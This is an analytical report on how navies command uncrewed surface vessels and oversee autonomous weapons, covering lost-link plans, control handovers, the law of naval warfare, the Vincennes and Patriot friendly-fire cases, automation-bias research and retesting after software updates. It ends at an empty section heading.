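If the ship that controls an uncrewed vessel sinks, authority over the vessel passes to another officer in the chain of command, who may be unable to contact it for hours. Until then, the vessel follows the orders and lost-link plan stored aboard. The US Navy has not published a rule for this situation, and it is still working out who should command such vessels in routine operations.

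### Who supervises uncrewed vessels now

Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 1, based at Port Hueneme in California, runs the US Navy's medium uncrewed vessels. The Navy set it up in 2022 to test the vessels and bring them into the fleet, and it operates the prototypes Mariner, Ranger, Sea Hunter and Seahawk, according to the U.S. Navy. An officer with the rank of commander leads its 145 sailors, according to DVIDS's *USVRON-1 earns second consecutive Unit Tactics Award*, from the US military's media service. Divisions within the squadron operate the vessels. The first commanding officer of Division 12 was a lieutenant commander whose team ran several of them, as Davidson (2026), in *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour*, reported. The accountable officer therefore commands a unit that operates vessels, whereas a destroyer's captain commands one ship.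 A separate squadron in San Diego has overseen small uncrewed vessels since April 2025, according to Millar (2025), in *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 7 Established!*

The Navy has not said how many operators watch each vessel. Dividing 145 sailors by four prototypes gives about 36 per vessel, but that figure includes planners, technicians and everyone off watch.

Operators may work ashore, aboard another ship or close to the vessel. On 19 April 2026 a petty officer from Division 13 steered Seahawk by local remote control, according to Plummer's *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2026). Plummer also reported that destroyer squadron staff aboard the carrier trained with the division in the same exercise. This suggests that specialists operate the vessel while the strike group's staff decide what it should do, but the Navy has not confirmed this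 arrangement for the deployment that followed.

The carrier group sailed in late September 2026 according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), or on 8 October according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, had said in February he was not ready to release a strategy for uncrewed systems because the Navy was still settling their command structure. He has suggested a single commander for all uncrewed systems. Bradley Martin, a retired captain at the research organisation RAND, would rather leave them with the existing surface, air and undersea communities, because another commander means more coordination. Martin expects the deployment to show what command and control Seahawk needs, according to Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier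 is about to deploy with a robot ship*. A single commander would make it easier to decide who takes control of a vessel whose controlling ship has sunk, but that commander's staff might be thousands of miles from the battle.

Most of the Royal Navy's experience with uncrewed vessels is with mine-hunting boats. Its Mine and Threat Exploitation Group controls them from centres ashore or from a support ship, and one boat, Hebe, can carry a crew who control two smaller ones. These boats usually search a limited area near their operators, who seldom have to leave them unsupervised for hours.

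### Why a vessel may stay silent on purpose

Two receivers can locate a radio transmitter by each measuring the direction of its signal and finding where the two bearings cross. Warships therefore limit their transmissions near an enemy, a practice called emission control. An uncrewed vessel that streamed camera pictures all night would reveal its position, as would a destroyer that kept replying. An hour after sending one short burst, however, a vessel moving at 15 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles.

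An uncrewed vessel can still receive orders without replying, as submarines do, although the sender then can't tell whether the orders arrived. Loss of contact is therefore normal in wartime, and designers have to decide how long the vessel should go without contact before treating it as a fault.

Suppose the vessel listens for a coded message every two hours and misses one in 20 because of weather or interference. If it treated one missed message as a lost link, it would abandon its patrol unnecessarily about every 40 hours. If it waited for three misses in a row, false alarms would fall to about one every two years, but it could take six hours to react to a real loss. The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but an enemy who jams the broadcast all night can cause three in a row.

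### What a vessel can do when the link fails

Engineers and commanders choose the lost-link behaviour before the vessel sails. No option is safe everywhere.

| Behaviour | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The orders are recent and the task is harmless | The vessel follows outdated orders, or attacks with nobody watching |
| Loiter in a set area | Another ship is likely to come for it | It blocks traffic, and an enemy can find and board it |
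| Return to a meeting point | The route is clear and fuel is limited | An enemy follows it to the fleet, or the ship it expects to meet has gone |
| Anchor | The water is shallow and friendly | It can't move away from danger or a boarding party |
| Disable itself | Capture would be worse than losing the vessel | It drifts into other ships, or sinks and can't be recovered |

Anchoring is rarely possible in the open Pacific, which is about 4,000 metres deep on average. A vessel that stops its engines may drift at one knot, or 24 nautical miles a day, which could carry it across a shipping lane or into another country's waters.

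Capture is a realistic danger. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider off the Philippines and returned it five days later. In 2022 Iranian ships seized American Saildrone vessels twice within a few days. They released one after about four hours, when a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived, and returned two others the next day. US officials said the cameras on those two were missing. American ships were near enough to notice each capture, but if a vessel is keeping radio silence far from its fleet, its capture might go unnoticed.

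A vessel could disable itself without sinking by erasing its codes and its recognition model when someone forces a hatch. It might also erase them if a wave broke the hatch, so designers would want it to detect two different signs of a boarding before erasing anything.

An uncrewed vessel needs reliable navigation to return home after losing contact. Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, and an Iranian engineer claimed that his side had jammed its link and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals. American officials blamed a malfunction. Ocean News reports Leidos's claim that Seahawk can follow its waypoints without GPS, switch to backup communications and keep out of designated areas. Those functions would help in such a situation, but Leidos has published no failure rates for them. *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, in The Maritime Executive,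 relays a company account of a demonstration lasting about three and a half hours, in which a 368-ton vessel responded to system failures while being monitored from control stations ashore. The article does not specify whether the failures included loss of the link.

A sensible plan combines several behaviours. The vessel might continue for a few hours, loiter until its fuel falls to a set reserve, and then head for a meeting point away from the fleet.

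### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) has no separate clause on lost links. Its limits on time and area still apply, and a weapon that can't stay within them while the link is down must end the engagement, because it can't get more input from an operator. The directive also requires designers to minimise the consequences of failures, including those caused by degraded communications and jamming. The 2012 version already mentioned degraded communications, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted when that version was published.

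The 2012 version also required that, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select and engage any target that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule. The omission may change little, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to engage only targets an operator has selected.

Neither version of the directive forbids an approved autonomous weapon from attacking while out of contact. Whether it may attack depends on the senior officials' approval and the commander's orders. An operator can't supervise a weapon once the link is lost, so designers should make an operator-supervised weapon hold fire in that case unless its approval covers unsupervised use. The overdue revision may address lost links more directly.

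### Six hours without new orders

In the running example, the strike group commander has given the destroyer's captain tactical control of the patrol vessel, meaning the authority to direct its movements for this task. The plan names the captain of a frigate 90 nautical miles away as successor. The vessel keeps radio silence, listens every two hours for a message from the destroyer, and treats three missed messages as a lost link.

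| Time | What happens | Who holds authority | What the vessel may do | How another commander can take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | The captain orders a 12-hour patrol of a box 20 nautical miles square | Destroyer's captain | Patrol, avoid collisions, record contacts | The captain transfers it from the console |
| 00:50 | A missile sinks the destroyer | Frigate's captain, who hasn't heard yet | The same | The frigate has the codes but is out of radio range, and the enemy is jamming satellite links |
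| 02:00 | The first message is missing | Frigate's captain, told of the loss by the strike group | The same | An aircraft could relay the frigate's signal |
| 04:00 | The second message is missing, and the frigate heads for the box | Frigate's captain | The same | The frigate needs nearly three hours at 25 knots |
| 06:00 | The third message is missing | Frigate's captain | Stop patrolling, go to the waiting area, avoid collisions and listen | The frigate knows the waiting area from the plan |
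| About 07:00 | The frigate comes within radio range | Frigate's captain | Follow new orders | The frigate sends its codes and takes control |

For about six hours the frigate's captain has authority over the vessel but cannot control it. If the plan had not named a successor, authority would have returned to the strike group commander, who had delegated it.

The patrol box matters as much as the codes because it limits the area the frigate might have to search to 400 square nautical miles. Without it, a vessel travelling at 15 knots could be 90 nautical miles away after six hours, and the frigate might have to search about 25,000 square nautical miles.

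Radio range is the other limit. With one antenna 25 metres above the sea and the other at nine metres, the two vessels can communicate directly up to about 18 nautical miles apart. A helicopter at 900 metres could contact the uncrewed vessel by radio from about 73 nautical miles away, so one flying from the frigate at 120 knots would be in range within ten minutes. But the frigate's helicopter may be searching for the destroyer's survivors.

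The patrol vessel carries on with its patrol even though it might be the nearest ship to those survivors. The law of war requires the parties to search for shipwrecked sailors after an engagement, but only people in contact with the vessel can send it to help. An uncrewed vessel can make such a rescue. The Straits Times reported that a Corsair uncrewed vessel recovered two American helicopter pilots in the Middle East.

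Suppose the vessel carries missiles, and the destroyer's captain selected an enemy ship at midnight but told the vessel to wait for a better shot. By 06:00 that ship could have sailed 120 nautical miles at 20 knots. If the vessel keeps looking for it, its recognition software may pick out a different ship that looks similar. The two governments may also have agreed a ceasefire at 03:00, and nobody can pass that on to the vessel. Each target selection should therefore expire automatically, perhaps after half an hour, unless a human renews it. The fleet will lose some good shots this way, but it accepted that loss when it sent a vessel carrying a semi-autonomous weapon out of contact.

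### How another ship takes control

In a normal handover, the officers at both consoles agree on when control passes. If the ship carrying the first console sinks, the officer at the second must be able to take control alone. That officer needs compatible equipment, secret codes the vessel will accept, and a copy of the orders and the lost-link plan.

The most detailed published rules for such handovers are in a code for autonomous merchant ships, included in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Under the code, two places should never control a ship at the same time, and both the ship and the control centre should show who has control. A new master (captain) should have time to understand the situation before accepting responsibility. If intruders compromise a control centre,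 a separate mechanism should cut it off, and the ship should wait in a safe state until a secure centre can take over.

The destroyer might have lost only its power. If its console restarted at 07:30, the vessel could receive orders from two ships. Engineers can prevent this by giving each authorised takeover a number one higher than the last and having the vessel obey only orders carrying the highest valid number. The vessel also checks the codes so that it does not accept a number forged by the enemy.

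The frigate's captain could take control of the uncrewed vessel in stages. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for uncrewed aircraft, defines five levels of access, from receiving a drone's data second-hand to full control including launch and recovery. Under a similar arrangement at sea, the captain could look through the vessel's camera and check its fuel and weapon mode before taking over the steering.

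### Is an uncrewed vessel a warship?

Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry marks showing its nationality. A commissioned officer on the service list must command it, and its crew must be under regular armed forces discipline. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts this definition.

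The answer matters little for the unarmed patrol vessel, because Article 96 gives government ships on non-commercial service immunity from other states on the high seas, even if they are not warships. When China took the glider in 2016, the Pentagon demanded it back as a sovereign immune vessel and did not have to call it a warship. Iran said the vessels it had picked up were abandoned and endangered shipping, which is easier to argue when a vessel has nobody aboard and is not communicating.

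More is at stake if the vessel carries missiles, because under the traditional law of naval warfare only warships may attack or capture enemy ships. Some lawyers doubt that an uncrewed vessel qualifies, because the treaty requires a warship to be "manned by a crew" and its drafters knew only crews who sailed. Others think it can qualify because the rule's purpose was to have an identifiable officer answer for the ship and disciplined people run it, and both can work from ashore. The US Navy's legal handbook accepts remote command and crewing. On either view, a leased vessel operated by civilian contractors would have trouble meeting the requirement of military discipline.

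Some lawyers avoid the problem by treating an uncrewed boat as equipment of the warship that launched it, like a helicopter. This works less well for the uncrewed vessel Seahawk, which is too large for any escort to carry, and even less well for a boat whose mother ship has sunk.

Lost contact makes the dispute harder because nobody can change the plan of a silent uncrewed vessel, whereas a submarine out of touch for weeks has a captain aboard who can. For a silence of some hours, the better view is that an officer still commands the vessel, because command means the authority to give orders and the duty to answer for them. If command required the ability to change the plan, the vessel would stop being a warship every time an officer put it under radio silence. This argument weakens as the silence lengthens, and after a month it would be hard to say what the officer was still commanding.

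### Lookout and seamanship with nobody aboard

The collision regulations apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships and vessels out of contact. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Some readers think only a person can see and hear in this sense, while others would accept cameras and microphones that perform as well as a person. A vessel that relies on a remote operator as its lookout stops complying when the link fails, but one that relies on its onboard sensors may still comply. The patrol vessel's designers should therefore make sure its own sensors are good enough to keep a lookout for the whole patrol.

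Rule 2 is harder for software to follow. It holds owners, masters and crews responsible for neglecting precautions that good seamanship requires, and it allows a vessel to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. An experienced officer might slow down near a group of small lights because they look like fishermen working nets. Software with fixed rules would do the same only if an engineer had anticipated the situation.

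A vessel that can't manoeuvre because of exceptional circumstances shows two red lights, one above the other, to tell others to keep clear. A vessel that has lost only its link can still steer, so it isn't allowed to claim this status and must give way like any other. If its lost-link plan is to stop the engines, other crews may expect it to turn when it won't.

### The code for autonomous merchant ships

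The IMO adopted its code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a set of recommendations. It covers cargo ships and expressly excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it does not apply to Seahawk or the patrol vessel. A committee is due to start work in December 2026 on how to collect experience with the code, according to IFSMA, the international federation of shipmasters' associations. The IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to gCaptain.

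Under the code, every autonomous ship has a human master who is responsible for it at all times, whatever its mode of operation. The master must be aboard if anyone else is, but may otherwise work ashore. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. The master should be able to intervene when necessary, using an override that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. If a control centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authorities may have to review the assumptions behind the approval.

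A master who has lost contact with the ship can't intervene, so the code requires a fallback state, planned and tested in advance, which the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its approved limits. The ship should then alert its operators, and it should be able to anchor by itself or on a remote command. Depending on the risk, it may need more than one independent fallback available at any time.

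Navies could adopt much of this, especially the single responsible person and the tested fallback, but not the assumption that a ship should normally stay connected and report when it is in trouble. A merchant ship that reports trouble gets help, whereas the patrol vessel might reveal its position to the enemy. A naval version would need to set out how long the vessel may stay silent, what it may do meanwhile, and who takes responsibility if its commander does not regain contact.

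## How well does human override work in the time available?

A person can stop a mistaken shot only if they have time to notice the mistake and act. A ship's crew facing a low-flying missile may have about a minute, or only a few seconds. More time does not guarantee that an override will work, because crews with several minutes have also made fatal mistakes.

### How much time a missile leaves

The curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is close. If the radar is *h*₁ metres above the sea and the missile *h*₂ metres, the radar can first detect the missile at a distance in kilometres of about

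*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

For a radar 25 metres up and a missile flying at four metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√25 + √4), or 28.8 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 96 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes 32 seconds.

The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose the ship has to destroy the missile at least five kilometres away, and its software needs ten seconds to establish a track and identify it. Suppose also that the interceptor averages 700 metres per second and leaves the ship three seconds after someone authorises the shot. The interceptor's speed and launch delay match the record of an engagement by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. The other figures are illustrative.

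| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from the radar horizon to five kilometres from the ship | 79 s | 26 s |
| Tracking and identification | −10 s | −10 s |
| Launch after authorisation | −3 s | −3 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −7 s | −7 s |
| Left for a person to decide | 59 s | 6 s |
| Left if the crew also needs 14 s of console work, as on Vincennes | 45 s | None |
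| Share of the decision time for each of four missiles arriving together | 15 s | Under 2 s |

An officer facing one slow missile has time to look at the track, ask a question and decide. A fast missile leaves the officer six seconds, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to find out whether the software is wrong. If the interceptor misses, the fast missile reaches the ship less than six seconds later.

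Detecting the missile earlier helps far more than improving the consoles. A radar on a helicopter at 900 metres could detect the same missile from about 132 kilometres, which is more than seven minutes before it arrives at the slower speed and almost two and a half minutes at the faster. But the helicopter has to be in the air, on the right side of the ship and able to send its tracks to the crew.

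### The airliner that Vincennes shot down

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks and the buttons the crew pressed.

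The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with airlines. Its transponder, a device that answers radar queries with a code, sent a civilian code throughout the flight. The ship's crew nevertheless believed it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to about 12,400 feet when the captain decided to fire | Descending over the last 15 nautical miles |
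| Transponder | Civilian code | Military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots, in the ship's report afterwards |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, over three miles from its centre | Off the usual route and moving into an attack position |

The F-14 label began with a single reading on a separate device for querying transponders. The device accepted replies only from a chosen distance, and the sailor using it left it set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Investigators concluded that he had probably received a code from a military aircraft on the ground rather than from the airliner, because layers of air were carrying signals unusually far that day.

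The mistake about height is harder to explain. A petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. Three others supported him, but investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking his own console. The captain was following the gunboats on a large screen that couldn't show height in real time. Navy medical experts called the petty officer's error "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a threat unconsciously fits new evidence to it.

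The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited, partly because his ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. At about ten nautical miles he turned the firing key. The crew took 14 seconds to complete the remaining steps at their consoles, and the missiles launched 17 seconds after he turned the key. They hit the airliner 21 seconds after launch.

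The crew could have checked the aircraft's height on a console at any point in those minutes. They could also have queried the transponder again with the device set to the aircraft's actual distance. But the consoles were hard to use under stress. In the two minutes before Rogers turned the key, one operator pressed the same button more than 20 times because a colleague had not completed the step that would make it work.

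The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, and two of his sailors recalled identifying it as an airline flight. His decision was easier because the aircraft would pass well clear of his ship, but his crew showed that sailors could interpret the data correctly in the time available.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on Aegis data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single error was decisive, because Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified approaching aircraft as a possible attacker anyway. All three defended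 the decision to fire. The US military conducted the inquiry itself, without the wreckage or the flight recorder.

Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and officers to confirm important reports formally just before firing. Crist said he would correct a regional instruction to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The Navy later responded to the shootdown by setting up TADMUS, a research programme on decisions under stress.

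### The friendly aircraft that Patriot misclassified

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US units fired Patriot missiles at 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army research review, reports that the system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's own, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

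Patriot's operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who doubted an icon could compare the track's speed and height with those of a real missile, ask battalion headquarters or withhold fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to do any of this, and waiting could have killed them if the track had really been a missile.

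The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that other safeguards had failed too. The coded signals for recognising friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as they had in earlier exercises. Patriot batteries were often isolated, and some had weak links even to their battalion headquarters. The engagement procedure was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in the Iraq war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

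Those numbers make even a very accurate classifier dangerous. If the system mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be triggered by aircraft.

Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that operators' training had not covered this. Patriot's culture stressed reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had deteriorated. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

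The Army revised the software, tried moving the decision to fire to a better-informed battalion command post, and began changing its training. When it tested the new arrangement in 2006, conditions that could lead to friendly fire were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, and some simulated friendly-fire incidents occurred. The test crews had again received inadequate training, so the results are weak evidence of how well the new software would work with competent users.

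Rogers would have done better to rely on his ship's data, and the Patriot crews to question theirs. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, could therefore have prevented one accident and made the other more likely. Both crews needed a quick way to check the specific information on which the decision to fire depended.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias can weaken a user's ability to control an AI system. Some people have the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, and reject useful advice because it comes from a machine.

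Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, examined how knowledge of AI affects both tendencies. In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, the same task that the West Point cadets later did. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, which levelled off among the best informed. Results also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be. If these results apply to military crews, a short introduction to AI could make some new operators less careful.

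The cadets changed their answers after advice less often than young members of the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that this suggested that training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because people who enter a military academy differ from others in many ways. And changing fewer answers is an improvement only if people still accept good advice.

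A 1999 laboratory study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the errors more directly. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Those without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the important events, while those with it responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that correct gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. They were not trained crews, but the missed events resemble a warship that a recogniser never flags.

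Most experiments on advice from language models are civilian. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had already been trained in AI each diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. The researchers gave half the doctors advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors' average diagnostic score was about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and could check it in other ways. Headquarters staff reading a planning agent's recommendation might behave similarly, but an enemy would also be trying to mislead the agent.

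A planning agent may be harder to supervise than a program that answers one question. Richard and colleagues argue that when agents delegate tasks to one another, failures have consequences sooner and the supervisor has more to follow. They also argue that having an operator present does not prove that there is oversight. They did not test how well people supervise agents. Romeo and Conti (2025) note in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that research on automation bias with modern AI at work is still limited.

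Soldiers may also be warier than these experiments imply. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026) summarised a new study as finding that soldiers became more sceptical of an algorithm when the stakes were high, and that explanations changed their reaction. Another reader wondered whether the soldiers had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching them. Both comments are casual, but the question about observation applies to every experiment of this kind.

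### Limits and a default of holding fire

A limit that commanders set before a fight takes no time during it. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. If Patriot's software were barred from firing automatically at anything in such a corridor, an operator would not have to spot each misclassified aircraft there within ten seconds. But a real missile flying along the corridor would get closer before anyone fired at it.

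Flight 655 shows how a corridor can fail to protect an aircraft. The airliner was inside a recognised airway, but Rogers had seen commercial aircraft keep to the centre line, so he found it suspicious that this one was three or four miles to the side. Crowe argued afterwards that being in an airway proved little, because airways covered more than half of the Gulf and an attacker might use one to confuse its target. Iraqi military aircraft had already followed airways while attacking ships. A corridor works better if it is narrow, known to everyone and hard for an enemy to exploit. The instruction to label all tracks from Iran "assumed enemy" was also set in advance, and pushed the crew towards the wrong conclusion.

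A default of holding fire, like the Aegis key in its safe position, protects against a distracted operator, and it might have saved the Tornado if the crew had hesitated. It did not protect Flight 655, because Rogers deliberately turned the key. While the crew waits, a missile flying at 300 metres per second gets three kilometres closer every ten seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second gets nine kilometres closer. If people need ten seconds to make a useful check, this default is workable against the slow missile in the table but not against the fast one.

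Separate defaults for missiles and aircraft would not have saved Flight 655 either, because the system on Vincennes already waited for the captain's decision. He would still have needed better information about the aircraft.

### Displays and practice

Showing operators how sure a system is can help them when its reliability changes. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, 30 instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed icing. Half received only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its changing confidence in each diagnosis. Pilots with the changing display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The displayed confidence has to match how often the system is right, because operators would probably find it even harder to question the misclassification of a Tornado jet if the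 display showed "99% missile" beside it.

Reading a confidence figure takes perhaps a second or two, and checking a doubtful track takes longer. Against a fast missile, it may be better to use the figure to choose the software's mode than to show it to a busy officer. On USS Vincennes, the most useful extra display would have been an upward arrow on the large screen, showing that the approaching airliner was climbing.

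Practice with faulty AI also makes people check more. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people a decision aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that such practice reduced the risk of following wrong advice but might not remove it. The sample was small, and the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasts.

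Patriot crews had practised mainly routine drills. The Defense Science Board's full report, quoted by Hawley, called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". An instructor could show an airliner with a missile icon in one run and a real missile with the same icon in the next. Both are needed because crews who see only false alarms may learn to reject every alarm. But crews who learn to check the icon will spend a few more seconds on each decision.

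### How many systems one person can supervise

In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel in a simulation where each person redirected missiles in flight while doing other tasks. The missiles largely flew themselves, much as uncrewed vessels would. The participants coped with eight or 12 missiles, but with 16 they performed worse on three measures and understood the situation less well. The researchers suggested that performance falls sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

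That threshold can be used to estimate roughly how many of the hypothetical patrol vessels one operator can handle. Suppose each vessel needs the operator's help four times an hour, for 90 seconds each time. Each vessel then takes up six minutes of the operator's time per hour, or 10%, so seven vessels reach the threshold. If requests arrive at random, the operator will already be busy when about 70% of them arrive. With three vessels, that falls to 30%.

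Even 30% is too high if the request concerns a fishing boat 90 seconds away, because the operator needs all 90 seconds and any wait makes the answer late. A fleet could assign more operators or let urgent requests interrupt routine ones, but two urgent requests can still coincide. The vessels therefore need to avoid boats by themselves at short range, whatever the ratio of people to vessels. More operators help with decisions that can wait a few minutes, such as whether to follow a suspicious contact.

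Adding people slows decisions, because they have to talk to one another. Vincennes had a full watch, and its captain had put an experienced officer beside him as air-defence adviser. But that officer also had to report by radio to higher command, which according to the Department of Defense reduced his ability to assess the aircraft himself. Several sailors repeated the wrong report about the aircraft's height, which made it seem confirmed. It would be better to have one of them read the height directly from the data before hearing what the others thought.

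### Is a veto at these speeds only nominal?

Critics argue that a person who has six seconds to overrule a machine doesn't control it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that most military AI will work in a team with people, and that the greatest danger is people relying on it too much. If so, a person placed beside the machine may appear to be in control while the software makes the decision.

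The US government and Captain Galluch give the usual reply, that people exercise control earlier, when they choose the weapon's mode, targets and area. Just Security lists the time available to engage among the factors that determine how much human judgement is appropriate.

The reply is convincing for the fast missile over open sea. Its speed and height distinguish it from an airliner, the captain can choose when to allow automatic fire, and a final veto would add little except delay. The reply is much less convincing for the Tornado, because the final veto existed almost in name only and the earlier control was also poor. The crews were using a procedure designed for heavy missile attacks while many friendly aircraft were flying. The limits needed revising for those conditions, and the crews needed warning about the classifier's known errors.

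The Vincennes case suggests that a human veto can be more than nominal. Rogers had nearly four minutes, delayed firing once and could have delayed again. His veto failed because the people advising him misread the evidence. Automatic fire could have been even worse, because the system kept the label the crew had given the aircraft. A better display and an independent check might well have changed the outcome in the time he had.

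The patrol vessel's recogniser gives people even more time. A sailor on the destroyer can usually take several minutes to compare a warship alarm with the picture and the radar track. A planning agent at headquarters may leave hours. If people in those jobs approve whatever the software proposes, it is because they have too many decisions to make, can't see the evidence or have stopped looking at it, not because combat moves too fast.

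A navy can measure whether a crew's veto works by inserting false targets into exercises without warning the crew and counting how many attacks on them the crew stops. It also has to insert real targets, because otherwise a crew that stopped every attack would pass. Even if the crew stopped the attacks on all 20 false targets in a test, testers could say with 95% confidence only that it would miss fewer than about 14% of such targets. If it stopped only five of the 20, the safety case should no longer rely on the crew to catch the system's mistakes.

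## Who can restrict or withdraw a system once it is in service?

An official accepts a system's risk for one version of the software in one set of conditions, but both change. Suppliers retrain models and patch code, enemies learn to fool the sensors, and fishermen buy boats that look different from those in the test pictures. Someone then has to decide whether the old evidence still applies, and someone needs the power to stop the system across the whole fleet if it doesn't.

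### When an update needs a new test

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the services to test changes made to a weapon after its first operational test, to make sure that the changes have not weakened critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever they can. They look for new "operating states", which are conditions such as searching, tracking or holding fire. Each new or altered state needs its own tests. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

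These rules suit software with fixed logic. If an update lets a launcher go from tracking to firing without an operator's command, engineers can see the new step in the design. Retraining a recogniser, however, leaves every state and step in place and changes only which ships trigger them, so a service in a hurry could conclude that little had changed. The directive's wider duty to monitor for changes that call for more testing still applies, but it depends on someone noticing the change.

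For the hypothetical patrol vessel, a sensible team might sort updates like this.

| Update | Retest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New date format in the maintenance log | None beyond automatic checks | Nothing that steers or identifies ships uses it |
| Security patch to the operating system | Partial, on the vessel's own computer | It could delay messages or crash a program |
| Retrained recogniser | Partial, on the testers' secret pictures and then with a crew | Its answers may change for any kind of ship |
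| Permission for the software to choose targets | Full, with new legal and senior reviews unless an exemption applies | The vessel has become a different weapon |

A new version of the recogniser can score better overall and still do worse on some types of ship. Suppose the old version found 45 of the 50 warships in the test set and the new one finds 46. The new version may have found four of the five that the old one missed and lost three that the old one found. If all three are small missile boats, a captain who has learned to trust the system on missile boats is now worse off. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions picture by picture.

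Full retests take too long to repeat for every release. If the supplier updated the navigation software four times a year and testers staged 299 encounters for each update, at five a day, they would spend about 240 days a year on trials. Faster retesting depends on simulators and automated tests. In January 2026, GAO warned that the Navy had no cohesive plan for investing in its digital test tools and might not have the ones it says it needs. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) ask more broadly whether the Pentagon's ways of buying can keep pace with changing data and models.

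### Who can stop a system across the fleet

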